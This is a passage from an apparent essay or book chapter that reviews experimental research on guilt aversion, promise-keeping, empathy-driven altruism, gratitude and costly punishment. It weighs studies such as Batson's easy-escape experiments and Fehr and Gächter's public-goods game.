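Oddly, the model implies that if Ben believes Anna expects nothing, he can keep all 6 euros without feeling guilty, however sensitive to guilt he is. Likewise, a guilt-averse finder has no reason to return a lost wallet if he believes the owner has given up hope of seeing his 300 euros again. Battigalli and Dufwenberg measure disappointment against what the other person expected at the start, so we could avoid this result by starting the analysis before the owner dropped the wallet. But few people would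 think that what a finder owes depends on how optimistic the owner is.

Guilt aversion can also sustain bad conduct. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that when people choose at the same time, nobody randomises and chance plays no part, any pattern of choices that is stable among selfish people is also stable among guilt-averse ones. In a prisoner's dilemma where both players expect to be cheated, cheating lets neither of them down, so guilt does not deter it. If people are sensitive enough to guilt, it can also sustain an outcome that is good for everyone, but only once they expect that outcome of one another.

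Some kinds of guilt are weaker when a person is unobserved. Battigalli and Dufwenberg distinguish "simple guilt", which depends on how much you let someone down, from "guilt from blame", which depends on how much that person blames you. In one of the paper's examples, Cleo has 2 dollars, and Ann and Bob can each steal from her or abstain. Suppose that both have a guilt sensitivity of 1.5. If Ann alone steals, she gains 2 dollars but lets Cleo down by 2, so with simple guilt stealing is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to her, and she abstains. With guilt from blame, it matters that Cleo won't know who took the money. If she suspects Ann and Bob equally, Ann bears half the blame and stealing is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she steals. Only simple guilt is much use in the wallet case, because the owner has no idea whom to blame.

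### Why people keep promises

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested guilt aversion with students in Santa Barbara, who played a trust game once. Player A could stay out, which gave both players 5 dollars, or go in. If A went in, B could take 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or "roll" a die, which gave B 10 dollars and gave A 12, or nothing if the die came up 1. If A went in and received nothing, she couldn't tell whether B had taken the money or rolled a 1.

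In the model, B rolls if his guilt from not rolling would outweigh the 4 dollars he gives up by rolling. That guilt equals his sensitivity to guilt multiplied by the 10 dollars A can expect from a roll and by the probability he thinks A assigns to his rolling. His sensitivity must be above 0.4 if he thinks A is certain he will roll, and above 0.8 if he thinks A puts the chance at one half.

In some sessions one player could first send the other a written message. A message cannot change what anyone earns, so selfish players should ignore it. The researchers also ran sessions in which staying out paid each player 7 dollars.

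| Payoff for staying out | Messages | A went in | B rolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 56% | 44% |
| 5 | From B to A | 74% | 67% |
| 5 | From A to B | 67% | 39% |
| 7 | None | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | From B to A | 47% | 49% |

Messages from B made a large difference, but messages from A had no detectable effect. Of the B players who promised to roll, 79 per cent did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised but didn't. Other researchers repeated the experiment with extra safeguards for anonymity and got very similar results, so a wish to impress the experimenter is unlikely to explain why people kept their word.

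After the choices were made, the B players guessed what chance of a roll the A players who went in had expected. In all five kinds of session, B players who rolled made higher guesses than those who did not. In the sessions with messages from B and a 5-dollar payoff for staying out, the average guess was 73 per cent among those who rolled and 45 per cent among those who did not. Guilt aversion predicts this, since people who think others expect more of them should give more.

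But the guesses were only slightly higher for people who made a promise (63 per cent) than for people who did not (55 per cent), even though the gap in conduct between the two groups was large. People also chose whether to promise, so those who did may have been more cooperative from the start.

Another possibility is that people simply dislike lying, whatever anyone expects. Charness and Dufwenberg answer that bluffing at poker troubles nobody, because the other players don't expect the truth. Also, among B players who made similar guesses, those who could send a message were no more likely to roll than those who could only receive one. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) argue that simple guilt explains the main pattern in an experiment by Uri Gneezy, in which one player could gain a dollar by misleading another. The lie cost the victim 1 dollar in one version and 10 in another.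 A fixed dislike of lying would deter people equally in both versions, but guilt about letting someone down should deter them more in the second. However, someone who cared about the victim's money, and not about his expectations, would also be more reluctant to lie in the second version.

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated promises from the expectations they create. He had 192 students in Jena exchange messages in pairs, and most of them promised to roll. A random draw then gave one student in each pair the choice B had faced, with euros in place of dollars. Before these students chose, Vanberg gave half of them a new partner. Those students knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The partners knew only that a switch was possible, so those who had received a promise expected just as much after a switch as without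 one.

Among students who had promised to roll, 73 per cent rolled for the partner they had promised, but only 54 per cent rolled for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Yet the students thought both kinds of partner expected about the same of them (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). They thought a new partner who had received no promise expected much less (0.62), but 52 per cent still rolled, almost the same share as for new partners who had received one.

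Chatting alone seems unlikely to explain why the students treated their original partners better, because those who chatted without promising rolled only 52 per cent of the time for the person they had chatted with. However, this group was small and may have been less cooperative in general.

Vanberg concludes that people want to keep promises for their own sake. He adds that guilt may still be the reason, if people feel guilty about breaking a promise rather than about disappointing someone. There is some direct evidence for this kind of guilt. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* (Pulcu, Zahn and Elliott, 2013) describes a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which players could talk beforehand. Players felt guiltier when they broke an agreement to cooperate, especially if their partner had kept it.

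### Telling people what others expect

People's tendency to assume that others think as they do could also explain the link between guesses and conduct in the Santa Barbara experiment. A student who has already decided to roll may suppose that most people would, and that player A knows this. The decision would then produce the guess, and the guess would not be evidence of guilt.

*Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) removed this problem by telling people what their partners actually expected. The researchers asked each recipient to guess the outcome, paid for accurate guesses, and showed each guess to the person about to choose. Recipients didn't know their guesses would be shared, so they had no reason to exaggerate. If people are guilt-averse, those who see a high guess should give more.

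In Stockholm, 84 students divided 120 kronor with a stranger. Recipients expected 32 per cent on average and got 24 per cent, and the correlation between the two was −0.08. In Bergen, 88 students decided how much of 250 kroner to return to someone who had trusted them, and the corresponding correlation was 0.09. The third experiment, with 44 pairs, repeated the Santa Barbara game without messages and found a correlation of −0.07. The students who rolled had seen slightly lower guesses than those who did not, 42 per cent compared with 46. None of these correlations differed significantly from zero.

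These results are strong evidence against a large effect of expectations but weaker evidence against a smaller one, because 44 pairs are too few to rule out a correlation of, say, 0.2. Some people may also feel bound by a modest expectation and resent a greedy one, and the two reactions would partly cancel out in an average. None of the three experiments included a promise, and expectations might matter more when the person choosing is responsible for raising them.

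Later experiments have given some support to both guilt aversion and a preference for keeping one's word. The findings described here fit best with the view that people anticipate guilt about breaking their word or doing wrong, and much less about merely disappointing someone. This view is also closer to the ordinary meaning of guilt. A man who turns down a marriage proposal may disappoint someone terribly without having done anything wrong, and he may feel sorry without feeling guilty.

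If this is right, the finder of the wallet can anticipate guilt because she thinks keeping the money would be theft, without considering what the owner expects. But this makes anticipated guilt harder to distinguish from a sense of duty. Someone who kept promises out of duty, without expecting to feel bad about breaking them, would have made the same choices as Vanberg's students.

### Guilt and repair

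Guilt felt after a wrong is easier to study because researchers can induce it or ask about it. Pulcu and colleagues describe experiments that Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au published in 2003. People made to feel guilty cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The effect was especially strong in uncooperative people whose partner played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In the ultimatum game, people who recalled something they felt guilty about made higher offers. People who felt guilty about making an unfair offer made the same partner a higher one when they met again.

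The last finding most closely resembles how people make amends in everyday life, because the guilt concerned the person who later benefited. But offers in an ultimatum game may not reflect conscience alone, since a proposer who has treated someone badly may raise her next offer for fear that an angry responder will reject it. The same doubt applies to a later study in which proposers who anticipated more guilt offered more.

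In *Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it*, Skatova, Spence and colleagues (2017) studied guilt in repeated group interactions. Participants imagined they shared a house with three strangers. In each of ten rounds, everyone privately chose to use between 5 and 20 units of electricity. Each person earned money for the units they used, but all four split the bill equally, so a heavy user profited at the others' expense. After seeing what the group had used, participants rated their guilt and anger from 1 to 7. They then played ten more rounds with new housemates.

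Players felt guiltier when they had used more than the others, and guilt was associated with lower use in the next round. Prosocial players (those who used 7 units or fewer in the first round) cut their use after feeling guilty in 71 per cent of cases. Moderate players did so in 59 per cent of cases, and selfish players (those who used 18 or more in the first round) in only 31 per cent. All three groups were about equally likely to retaliate when angry.

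The title makes guilt sound more powerful than it was. Cooperation declined in both halves of the experiment, with average use rising from 12.6 to 14.8 units in the first half and from 13.6 to 15.6 in the second. Participants retaliated in 57 per cent of the cases where others had used more than they had, but cut back in only 36 per cent of the cases where they had used more themselves. In the first and last rounds of each half, average guilt was never much above 2 on the seven-point scale. The researchers estimated that guilt accounted for about 4 per cent of the effect that others' restraint had on a player's next choice. Groups with at least three prosocial players earned an average of 16.3 units of money, compared with 11.2 for groups with three selfish ones. But people who care about their housemates may both feel guilty and cut back, without guilt causing much of the restraint.

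Other research conflicts with the finding that guilt has little effect on selfish people. Pulcu and colleagues report a 2007 study by Ilona de Hooge and colleagues in which guilt made only selfish people more cooperative, possibly because cooperative people were already giving about as much as they were willing to. The source of the guilt also differed between studies. Ketelaar and Au's participants recalled a guilty episode or were made to feel guilty by the researchers, whereas the housemates had to notice their own overuse and feel bad about it. Selfish people may respond to guilt when something makes them feel it, but seldom feel it on their own.

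### People who are prone to guilt

If guilt guards people against temptation, those who feel it easily should behave better than others, even when they are unlikely to be caught. According to Pulcu and colleagues, Taya Cohen and colleagues found that people who were more prone to guilt about their own moral lapses were less likely to exploit a legal loophole, lie for money or in business negotiations, or harm their workplace.

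An appeal to emotional dispositions needs separate evidence of this kind. It makes it more plausible that a finder who felt nothing in particular on the path was honest partly because she is prone to guilt. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because someone who cares about honesty for other reasons will also expect to feel bad about cheating. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how prone people are to guilt without changing their values, which is much harder than making them feel guilty briefly.

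Strong guilt can also be misplaced. Pulcu and colleagues describe "survivor guilt" in people who have wronged nobody. Doctors noticed it in the Korean War among soldiers who had survived grenade explosions that killed others, and transplant patients can feel it towards people still waiting for an organ. Excessive or inappropriate guilt is a recognised symptom of major depression. Even people who had fully recovered from depression scored higher than healthy people on survivor guilt and on guilt about events outside their control.

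Excessive guilt does not clearly make people kinder or more honest. In one study that Pulcu and colleagues cite, depressed patients made fair offers in the ultimatum game more often than healthy people did. In another, people with symptoms of depression cheated more often than others when they had the advantage in a prisoner's dilemma. Depression changes much besides guilt, so we cannot infer the effect of guilt alone from either result.

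Even well-founded guilt can lead to an unfair act, because it directs attention to the victim. In later experiments, De Hooge and colleagues found that guilty people gave their victim more at a third person's expense rather than their own. A father who missed his daughter's birthday, for example, might ease his guilt by spending with her the Saturday he had promised to his son.

People can also escape guilt without behaving any better. They can make excuses afterwards, as Miceli and Castelfranchi observed, or they can avoid the situation in the first place. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes gave people 10 dollars to share with a stranger, then offered them 9 dollars to leave quietly so that the stranger would never learn about the money. Some took the 9 dollars, giving up a dollar to avoid the choice, even though they could have stayed, given nothing and kept all 10. A guilt-averse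 person might well do this, because a stranger who doesn't know about the money won't expect a share of it. Similarly, someone who dreads feeling guilty might look away when she sees a wallet on the path.

### Why guilt could evolve

Frank asked how people could benefit from an emotion that costs them money. The puzzle is harder because guilt also leads people to accept punishment and sometimes to punish themselves. O'Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, approaches the puzzle through the behaviour that guilt causes. If that behaviour benefits a person in certain conditions, guilt can spread in those conditions.

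Anticipated guilt can benefit the person who feels it. A hunter who would feel guilty about keeping all her meat shares it dependably. If her neighbours share with those who share and punish those who don't, she gains from their generosity and avoids punishment. A shrewd selfish hunter would also share when she thought she might be caught, but she would sometimes misjudge the risk and get caught.

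Guilt can also keep people working on a joint project. In O'Connor's example, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 2 for certain, and one left hunting the stag alone gets nothing. Staying with the stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to stay. Guilt about deserting a partner therefore benefits people whose partners are already mostly reliable and harms people whose partners are not.

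Guilt felt after a wrong needs another explanation, because by then the harm is done. In *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018), Rosenstock and O'Connor argue that this guilt helps people recover from mistakes. They model pairs who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In each round, a player has a small chance of making the wrong move by accident. Many players respond to any cheating by cheating for the rest of the encounter, so a single accident can end cooperation.

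Guilt-prone players follow the same rule, except that they apologise after a slip and forgive others who apologise. Fakers exploit this by cheating in every round and apologising each time. The sacrifice an apology requires, such as a gift or a penance, keeps fakers out. If there is always a 95 per cent chance of another round, an encounter lasts 20 rounds on average. An honest player who restores good relations then gains 1 point in each later round, or about 19 points in all. A faker who obtains forgiveness gains 2 points in the next round and must then apologise again. O'Connor gives the example of a bakery worker who has stolen a cupcake and offers to clean the whole factory. The offer makes sense if he plans to stay honest and keep his job for years, but not if he plans to steal another cupcake tomorrow.

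If fake apologies always worked, a faker would earn 3 points a round against a guilt-prone player, minus the points lost by apologising. Two guilt-prone players earn about 2 points a round with each other, so an apology would have to take away more than about 1 point to keep fakers out. The loss can be much smaller if players see through even a few of the fakes. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's simulations, when 95 per cent of fake apologies worked, guilt was most likely to spread if an apology took away 0.4 points. When 90 per cent worked, the best loss for spreading guilt was 0.2 points. When fakes worked less often than that, any loss from apologising made guilt less likely to spread.

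This helps with a weakness in Frank's theory, which relies on visible signs of emotion. Guilt has no distinctive facial expression or posture, so it is easier to fake than joy or fear. In this model, people need to be only slightly good at detecting false remorse, because the cost of apologising deters most of the remaining fakers. There is experimental evidence that people discount remorse they find suspicious. Shore and Parkinson report in *Interpersonal effects of strategic and spontaneous guilt communication in trust games* that people reacted less harshly to a partner who expressed guilt after breaking trust, but that this effect was weaker when the guilt looked like a tactic.

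The model is better at explaining how guilt could persist than how it began. A population in which everyone cheats is also stable, so a few guilt-prone people could not take it over. The guilt-prone strategy also combines apologising with forgiving those who apologise, and the model doesn't explain how the two came together. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare this combination to a green beard, a visible marker whose bearers help one another, where the link between the marker and the helping also needs an explanation.

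Rosenstock and O'Connor's guilt-prone players also follow a rule of behaviour and have no feelings. A creature that apologised at some loss to itself and then cooperated would do equally well if it felt nothing. Rosenstock and O'Connor accept this, but reply that humans did evolve guilt, so the question is what conditions favoured it. That is a fair answer about human history, but it leaves open whether some other mechanism could do the same job.

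Guilt may instead have spread because groups of guilt-prone people did better than other groups, even though guilt burdened each member. But people without guilt would prosper inside such a group at the others' expense. In 2022, Grant Ramsey and Michael Deem proposed another solution, centred on empathy and on what people do after a wrong. Someone moved by the distress she has caused has a reason to put it right before anybody asks for an apology. This could explain why apologising and making amends go together with real concern for the victim, a link that Rosenstock and O'Connor assume in their model. Psychopathy seems to fit the proposal, but weak guilt and weak empathy both help define the disorder, so finding them together in patients is poor evidence that one depends on the other.

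## Empathy, gratitude and moral anger under cost

Guilt concerns wrongdoing, but people also make sacrifices when refusing would not be wrong. Few people think anyone has a duty to give a kidney to a stranger, yet several thousand people have given one. Empathic concern is the obvious explanation for such help, though gratitude may explain some of it too. Moral anger may explain why people pay to punish cheats.

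### The empathy-altruism hypothesis

People who feel more for someone in need are usually more willing to help. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the psychologist Daniel Batson (2009) proposes the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to increase the other person's welfare. He disagrees with the cynical explanation that people help in order to relieve their own discomfort at watching someone suffer.

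Egoists and Batson disagree about whether a desire to help others can be ultimate, meaning held for its own sake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, someone wants to go to Main Street because they want an espresso and believe the best place to get one is there. The desire to go is instrumental, because it exists only for the sake of the coffee. Egoists think every desire to help is instrumental in this way and ultimately serves the helper. Batson thinks people who feel empathic concern sometimes want the other person to be better off and want nothing further from it. He does not claim that all unselfish help comes from empathic concern, and in an exchange published by the National Humanities Center (2009), he agrees that much helping by children and animals probably has another source.

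Nobody can observe an ultimate desire directly, so Batson offers people a way to get the selfish benefit without helping and sees whether they still help.

### The easy-escape experiments

In 1981 Batson and his colleagues showed students a recording that the students believed was live closed-circuit television. In it, Elaine, an accomplice posing as another student, appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while working on a task. After her second trial she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the research assistant suggested that the observer might take her place.

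The researchers told some students that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials, and told others that they would be free to go. They gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, which made her values and interests look either very similar to the student's own or very different. Earlier research had found that people feel more for those who resemble them.

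Suppose a student feels a great deal for Elaine but wants only to stop feeling bad herself. If the student has to keep watching, taking the shocks may be the best way to feel better. If she can leave, leaving works just as well and doesn't hurt, so she should be much less likely to help. Now suppose the student wants Elaine to stop suffering. Leaving wouldn't end Elaine's suffering, so the student should be about as likely to help whether or not she can leave. The table gives the share of students who agreed to take the shocks.

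| Elaine's values and interests | Leaving was easy | Leaving was difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Very different from the student's (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Very similar to the student's (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

An easy exit greatly reduced helping among students who had little in common with Elaine, but did not reduce it among those who resembled her. Each group had only 11 students, so 18 per cent is two people. But Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments that varied the exit in other ways and used a different person in need.

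In one experiment that broke the pattern, the researchers said that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even students who felt a lot of empathy helped less if they could leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is compatible with Batson's hypothesis, since a person can sincerely want to help someone and want even more to avoid pain. The result is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that empathic concern will hold people to a value under pressure, because an unselfish motive can still be weak.

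An egoist can also say that leaving the room does not end the discomfort. Someone who left her mother in distress, for example, would hardly expect to forget it soon. If students who felt strong empathy for Elaine expected to keep thinking about her, helping was the only way to feel better, and the egoist predicts the same results as Batson. In 2009 Stocks and colleagues varied how easy people thought it would be to forget the victim. Empathy was associated with helping even when people expected forgetting to be easy.

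Anticipated guilt is another possible motive, since a student who walks out on Elaine may expect to blame herself. Batson's group tested this in 1988 by requiring volunteers to pass a qualifying test before they could take a victim's shocks. The researchers told some volunteers that most people failed the test. Anyone who only wanted to avoid blame could then volunteer and not try very hard. When participants thought the test was hard, those who felt little empathy did worse, while those who felt a lot did better, as we would expect if they wanted to spare the victim.

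### Cialdini's rival explanations

The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. If so, people who expect something else to cheer them up soon should have less reason to help. Cialdini and Mark Schaller reported some support for this the next year, though they admitted it was weak. Batson's group ran two similar experiments and found that people who felt strong empathy helped whether or not they expected their mood to improve.

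Ten years later, Cialdini and his colleagues proposed that people help others because they feel a sense of "oneness" with them. To measure oneness, they asked people to choose, from pairs of increasingly overlapping circles, the pair that best described their relationship with a person in need, and to say how readily they would use the word "we" for the two of them. In three studies, oneness explained helping, and empathy added nothing to the explanation. If helpers see themselves in the person in need, their motive may be self-interested.

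This last step does not follow. A woman of 30 who saves for old age is looking after herself, because she will be the one spending the money at 70. But someone who chooses two heavily overlapping circles doesn't believe that she is the other person or that she will feel the other person's shocks. At most, her choice shows that she feels close to the person or thinks they are alike. The claim that empathy plays no part in causing the help is more serious. Batson's group replied that the studies' methods were flawed, and found a clear role for empathy in two experiments designed to avoid those flaws.

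Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues answered in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* that a proper test must measure every plausible explanation other than altruism and check whether empathy still predicts helping after controlling for them all. No experiment could fully satisfy this demand, because critics can always propose another explanation. The question in their title is harder to dismiss, because Batson mostly studied help that took an afternoon or a few mild shocks, which tells us little about whether empathy motivates larger sacrifices.

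The link between empathy and helping is well established. In 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed it with 680 online participants, using an analysis they had fixed in advance. Batson also has good evidence against several selfish explanations for this helping. But he has not shown that the remaining motive is concern for the victim, because his experiments were not designed to rule out that people help in order to follow a moral principle or a social norm.

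### Giving up money to spare someone pain

FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2015), in *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, used higher stakes. Each participant began with £20 and made 20 decisions, each about £1. Keeping the whole pound gave a person in another room the strongest shock, giving up part of it made the shock weaker, and giving up all of it prevented the shock. After each decision, the participant watched footage of the other person reacting, which was again prerecorded. At the end, a button multiplied the remaining money by a random number up to 10, so the full £20 could become £200. Participants could leave at any time and still collect their hourly pay.

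Participants kept £12.71 of the £20 on average, though one kept only £3.80 and another kept £19. Only one person chose "no shock" more than once. A questionnaire had measured how readily participants generally felt empathic concern and how readily they became upset themselves (personal distress). People with more empathic concern gave up more money (r = 0.53), but personal distress was not detectably related to the amount they gave up (r = 0.16).

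This fits Batson's view, but the data are too weak to support the paper's title. The analysis covered only 17 people, so the first result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the second with one as high as 0.5. The next shock also tended to be weaker when the last video had upset the participant more. People who are not generally prone to distress may therefore still act to relieve their own distress when they have just watched someone in pain.

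Pain may also be a special case. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, participants divided either electric shocks or cash between themselves and another person, and were significantly more altruistic with the shocks. Fifteen of the 47 kept more than half of the shocks for themselves. A lost wallet contains only money, and the finder can't see its owner's distress, so we should expect empathic concern to motivate less help for the owner than for someone wincing on a screen.

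Experiments that manipulate empathy have had mixed results. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Empathic Concern on Prosocial Behavior in Gain and Loss Contexts*, found that people were more willing to pay to help someone when the researchers had induced high empathic concern for that person. But in three experiments with 1,188 people, *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* found that manipulating empathy did not affect how quickly participants learned to make choices that benefited real people in need.

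### People who give a kidney to a stranger

*Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of vegetarian children, begins by discussing extreme altruism. It cites an estimate of more than 1,000 kidney donations to strangers in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States between 2001 and 2022. These donors undergo major surgery for someone they will probably never meet, which researchers could not ethically ask of participants in a laboratory study.

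In 2014, the psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues published the first brain-imaging study of such donors, comparing 19 of them with 20 other people. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that the donors had a larger right amygdala, a region involved in recognising fear, even after allowing for overall brain size. They also responded more to fearful faces and less to angry ones. According to *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy*, people with psychopathy differ from the average in the opposite direction and are less sensitive to fearful faces. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O’Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019) reports that donors' brain responses to a stranger's distress resembled their responses to their own distress more closely than other people's did.

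A strong response to a frightened face does not by itself show concern for the person. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review of brain and bodily measures, found that studies consistently linked altruistic acts to brain regions involved in reward but gave mixed results for the amygdala. Researchers also studied the donors only after the operation, so they cannot be sure that all the differences existed beforehand.

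Marsh's group then looked for what different kinds of extreme altruist have in common. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* tested 554 people, of whom 347 had made very rare and substantial sacrifices to help others. These altruists included organ donors and 27 people who had won a medal for heroic rescues. They were best distinguished from the comparison group by higher scores on honesty and humility, more willingness to share with people who were not close to them, and less personal distress. The finding on distress supports Batson's distinction between concern and distress, but a strong tendency to empathic concern was not among the traits that best distinguished the altruists.

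People may make costly sacrifices out of conviction as well as feeling. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 kidney donors with 58 similar people. The donors cared more about preventing harm and agreed more strongly that we should help everyone impartially, though they were no more willing to harm one person to help others. Such altruists give reasons ranging from religious faith to explicit calculations about the greatest overall welfare. A donor who feels strongly for sick strangers and also believes in helping them could have acted on either the feeling or the belief.

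### The case against empathy

Jesse Prinz thinks that moral judgements consist of emotional attitudes, but he argued in two 2011 papers that morality does not need empathy. People can judge it wrong to evade taxes or steal from a department store without thinking of any victim's suffering. He also thinks that empathy is a weak motive that contributes almost nothing when helping requires sacrifice, and that anger and guilt are stronger motives. The psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar case in *Against Empathy* (2016), with the example that someone can wade into shallow water to save a drowning child without feeling what it is like to drown.

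Both also think that empathy misdirects people. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) summarise the evidence for this in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*. People feel more for a victim with a name and a photograph than for an anonymous one, and more for friends and people like themselves than for distant strangers. Their concern also does not grow in proportion to the number of people who suffer. Batson's experiment with Elaine relied on people's partiality towards those like themselves, since the students felt for her when her questionnaire resembled their own.

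Batson and his colleagues showed in 1995 that empathy can lead people to act unfairly. They played students an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for a charity's help. They asked some students to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective, then let them all choose whether to move her up the list, ahead of children who had a better claim. Of the students who imagined her feelings, 73 per cent moved her, compared with 33 per cent of those who tried to stay objective. In a companion experiment, students who favoured the person they felt for agreed with everyone else that doing so was less fair.

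So empathic concern can overcome a person's sense of fairness, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is a weak motive. But the students gave up nothing by moving Sheri up the list. The other children bore the loss, much as third parties did when De Hooge's guilty participants made amends. The experiment therefore supports the charge that empathy is partial, but provides little evidence about whether it can move people to make sacrifices of their own.

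People may also avoid empathy in the first place. In 2019 Daryl Cameron and his colleagues let people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. With one deck, participants described a pictured person objectively, and with the other they tried to share the person's feelings. Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants chose the empathy deck only about 35 per cent of the time, even though neither choice cost them any money. They tended to find empathy more effortful and unpleasant than describing, and thought they were worse at it. When the researchers told some people they were good at empathy, the avoidance disappeared.

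Bloom objects to sharing other people's feelings and recommends compassion instead. His "compassion" is close to Batson's "empathic concern", so much of the dispute over whether empathy is good for people is about terminology. The charge of partiality remains, because the students in Batson's study favored Sheri out of concern for her, and concern is what Bloom would keep.

Law and colleagues tried to answer this charge by studying people who make great sacrifices to help strangers. They compared 65 organ donors with 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide where money will do the most good, and with 176 ordinary people. The effective altruists gave away 15.5 per cent of their income on average and the donors 10.5 per cent. The effective altruists tended to reason better and the donors to be more empathic, but each ability separately predicted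 more impartial and effective choices, and people who had both often made the most impartial choices. In a task about sharing money with people at various social distances, the donors were more generous than the effective altruists.

These correlations among unusual people don't show that making an ordinary person more empathic would make her more impartial. Increasing empathy may also be difficult, as Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets suggest in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*. The critics seem right that empathy is a poor guide to who should get help, but the donors' behavior suggests they are wrong that it can never extend to distant people or survive a high cost.

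### Gratitude and patience

Haidt reported in 2003 that there was no evidence of grateful people helping anyone but their benefactor. Three years later, Monica Bartlett and David DeSteno provided such evidence. Their participants finished a long, dull computer task, and then the screen went blank and it seemed they would have to start again. A woman working for the researchers, posing as another participant, found the fault and fixed it. Soon afterwards she asked for help with a tedious survey. Participants she had helped spent longer on it than people who had watched an amusing film, so a good mood was not the explanation.

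In a second experiment, grateful participants also worked longer for a stranger. In a third, this extra help vanished when the researchers reminded participants who had caused their gratitude. People were apparently treating a feeling about one person as a reason to help another, and stopped once they noticed, which makes gratitude a fragile basis for helping strangers. A 2017 meta-analysis of 91 studies by Lawrence Ma and two colleagues found an average correlation of 0.37 between gratitude and prosocial behaviour. The link was strongest when people were repaying a benefactor directly.

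Gratitude might support commitment in a different way, by making people more patient. Temptation often makes a small gain now look better than a larger one later. In 2014 DeSteno and three colleagues asked each of 75 people to write about an event that had made them grateful, one that had made them happy, or an ordinary day. Participants then chose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later, some of which they actually received. The happy and neutral groups would give up 85 dollars in three months for about 55 dollars at once, while the grateful group wanted about 63 dollars.

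The difference is modest, and each group had only about 25 people. Leah Dickens and DeSteno later found that people who felt more grateful from day to day over three weeks were also more patient, but this was a correlation and came from the same laboratory. Both studies measured patience about the participants' own money. Patience can help a person see the later benefits of a good reputation, but it gives someone who finds a wallet no reason to return it if nobody will ever know.

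### Anger and costly punishment

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment on costly punishment in 2002. They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. Each unit a player put into a common project paid 0.4 units to all four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group as a whole gained. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 units. If one player kept all 20 while the other three contributed theirs, that player ended up with 44 and the other three with 24 each.

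In some rounds, players could then see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from its target. The researchers changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. A punisher therefore could not profit if the free rider improved, and a selfish player would never punish. Yet 84 per cent of the students punished at least once, mostly when they had contributed more than average and the target had contributed less. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it was not.

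Fehr and Gächter proposed that anger motivated the punishment. They asked the students to imagine contributing generously and then meeting a free rider, and most said they would be very angry. But answers about an imagined meeting are indirect evidence of why people punished in the game, and someone who punished out of a sense of justice might also report anger.

Empathic concern for a free rider's victims does not seem to be what motivates people to punish the free rider. In *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, participants watched one player treat another unfairly and could spend money either to help the victim or to punish the offender. Those with more empathic concern gave the victim somewhat more (r = 0.24), but this concern was unrelated to how much they punished (r = 0.00). *Punish the Perpetrator or Compensate the Victim?* also found no link between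 empathic concern and how bystanders responded to unfair players.

Bystanders may not be very angry either. In 2013 Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough found that people readily punished someone who had treated them unfairly, but those who saw a stranger treated unfairly reported little anger and hardly punished at all. This conflicts with Haidt's finding that film clips of injustice made viewers want the wrongdoers to suffer, but Haidt's viewers gave up nothing by wanting this, whereas Pedersen's participants had to pay to punish.

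Costly punishment also does not always support cooperation. When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter repeated the group experiment in 16 cities around the world in 2008, players in some cities punished generous contributors almost as heavily as free riders. These players may have resented looking selfish by comparison, or wanted revenge for earlier punishment. An emotion that makes people willing to pay to hurt someone can lead them to act on a grudge as easily as to enforce a norm.

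### Duration, reach and anonymity

In the laboratory, emotions usually affect behaviour for only minutes. In *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour*, Kjell and Thompson (2013) note that guilt made uncooperative players in Ketelaar and Au's study more cooperative only in the first 10 of 40 rounds, whereas the players' existing tendency to cooperate was evident throughout. In their own experiment with 95 students, this existing tendency affected cooperation, but writing about a guilty or joyful memory had no overall effect. Anger can pass just as quickly. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found that people who waited about ten minutes before replying to a low offer in the ultimatum game were much less likely to reject it.

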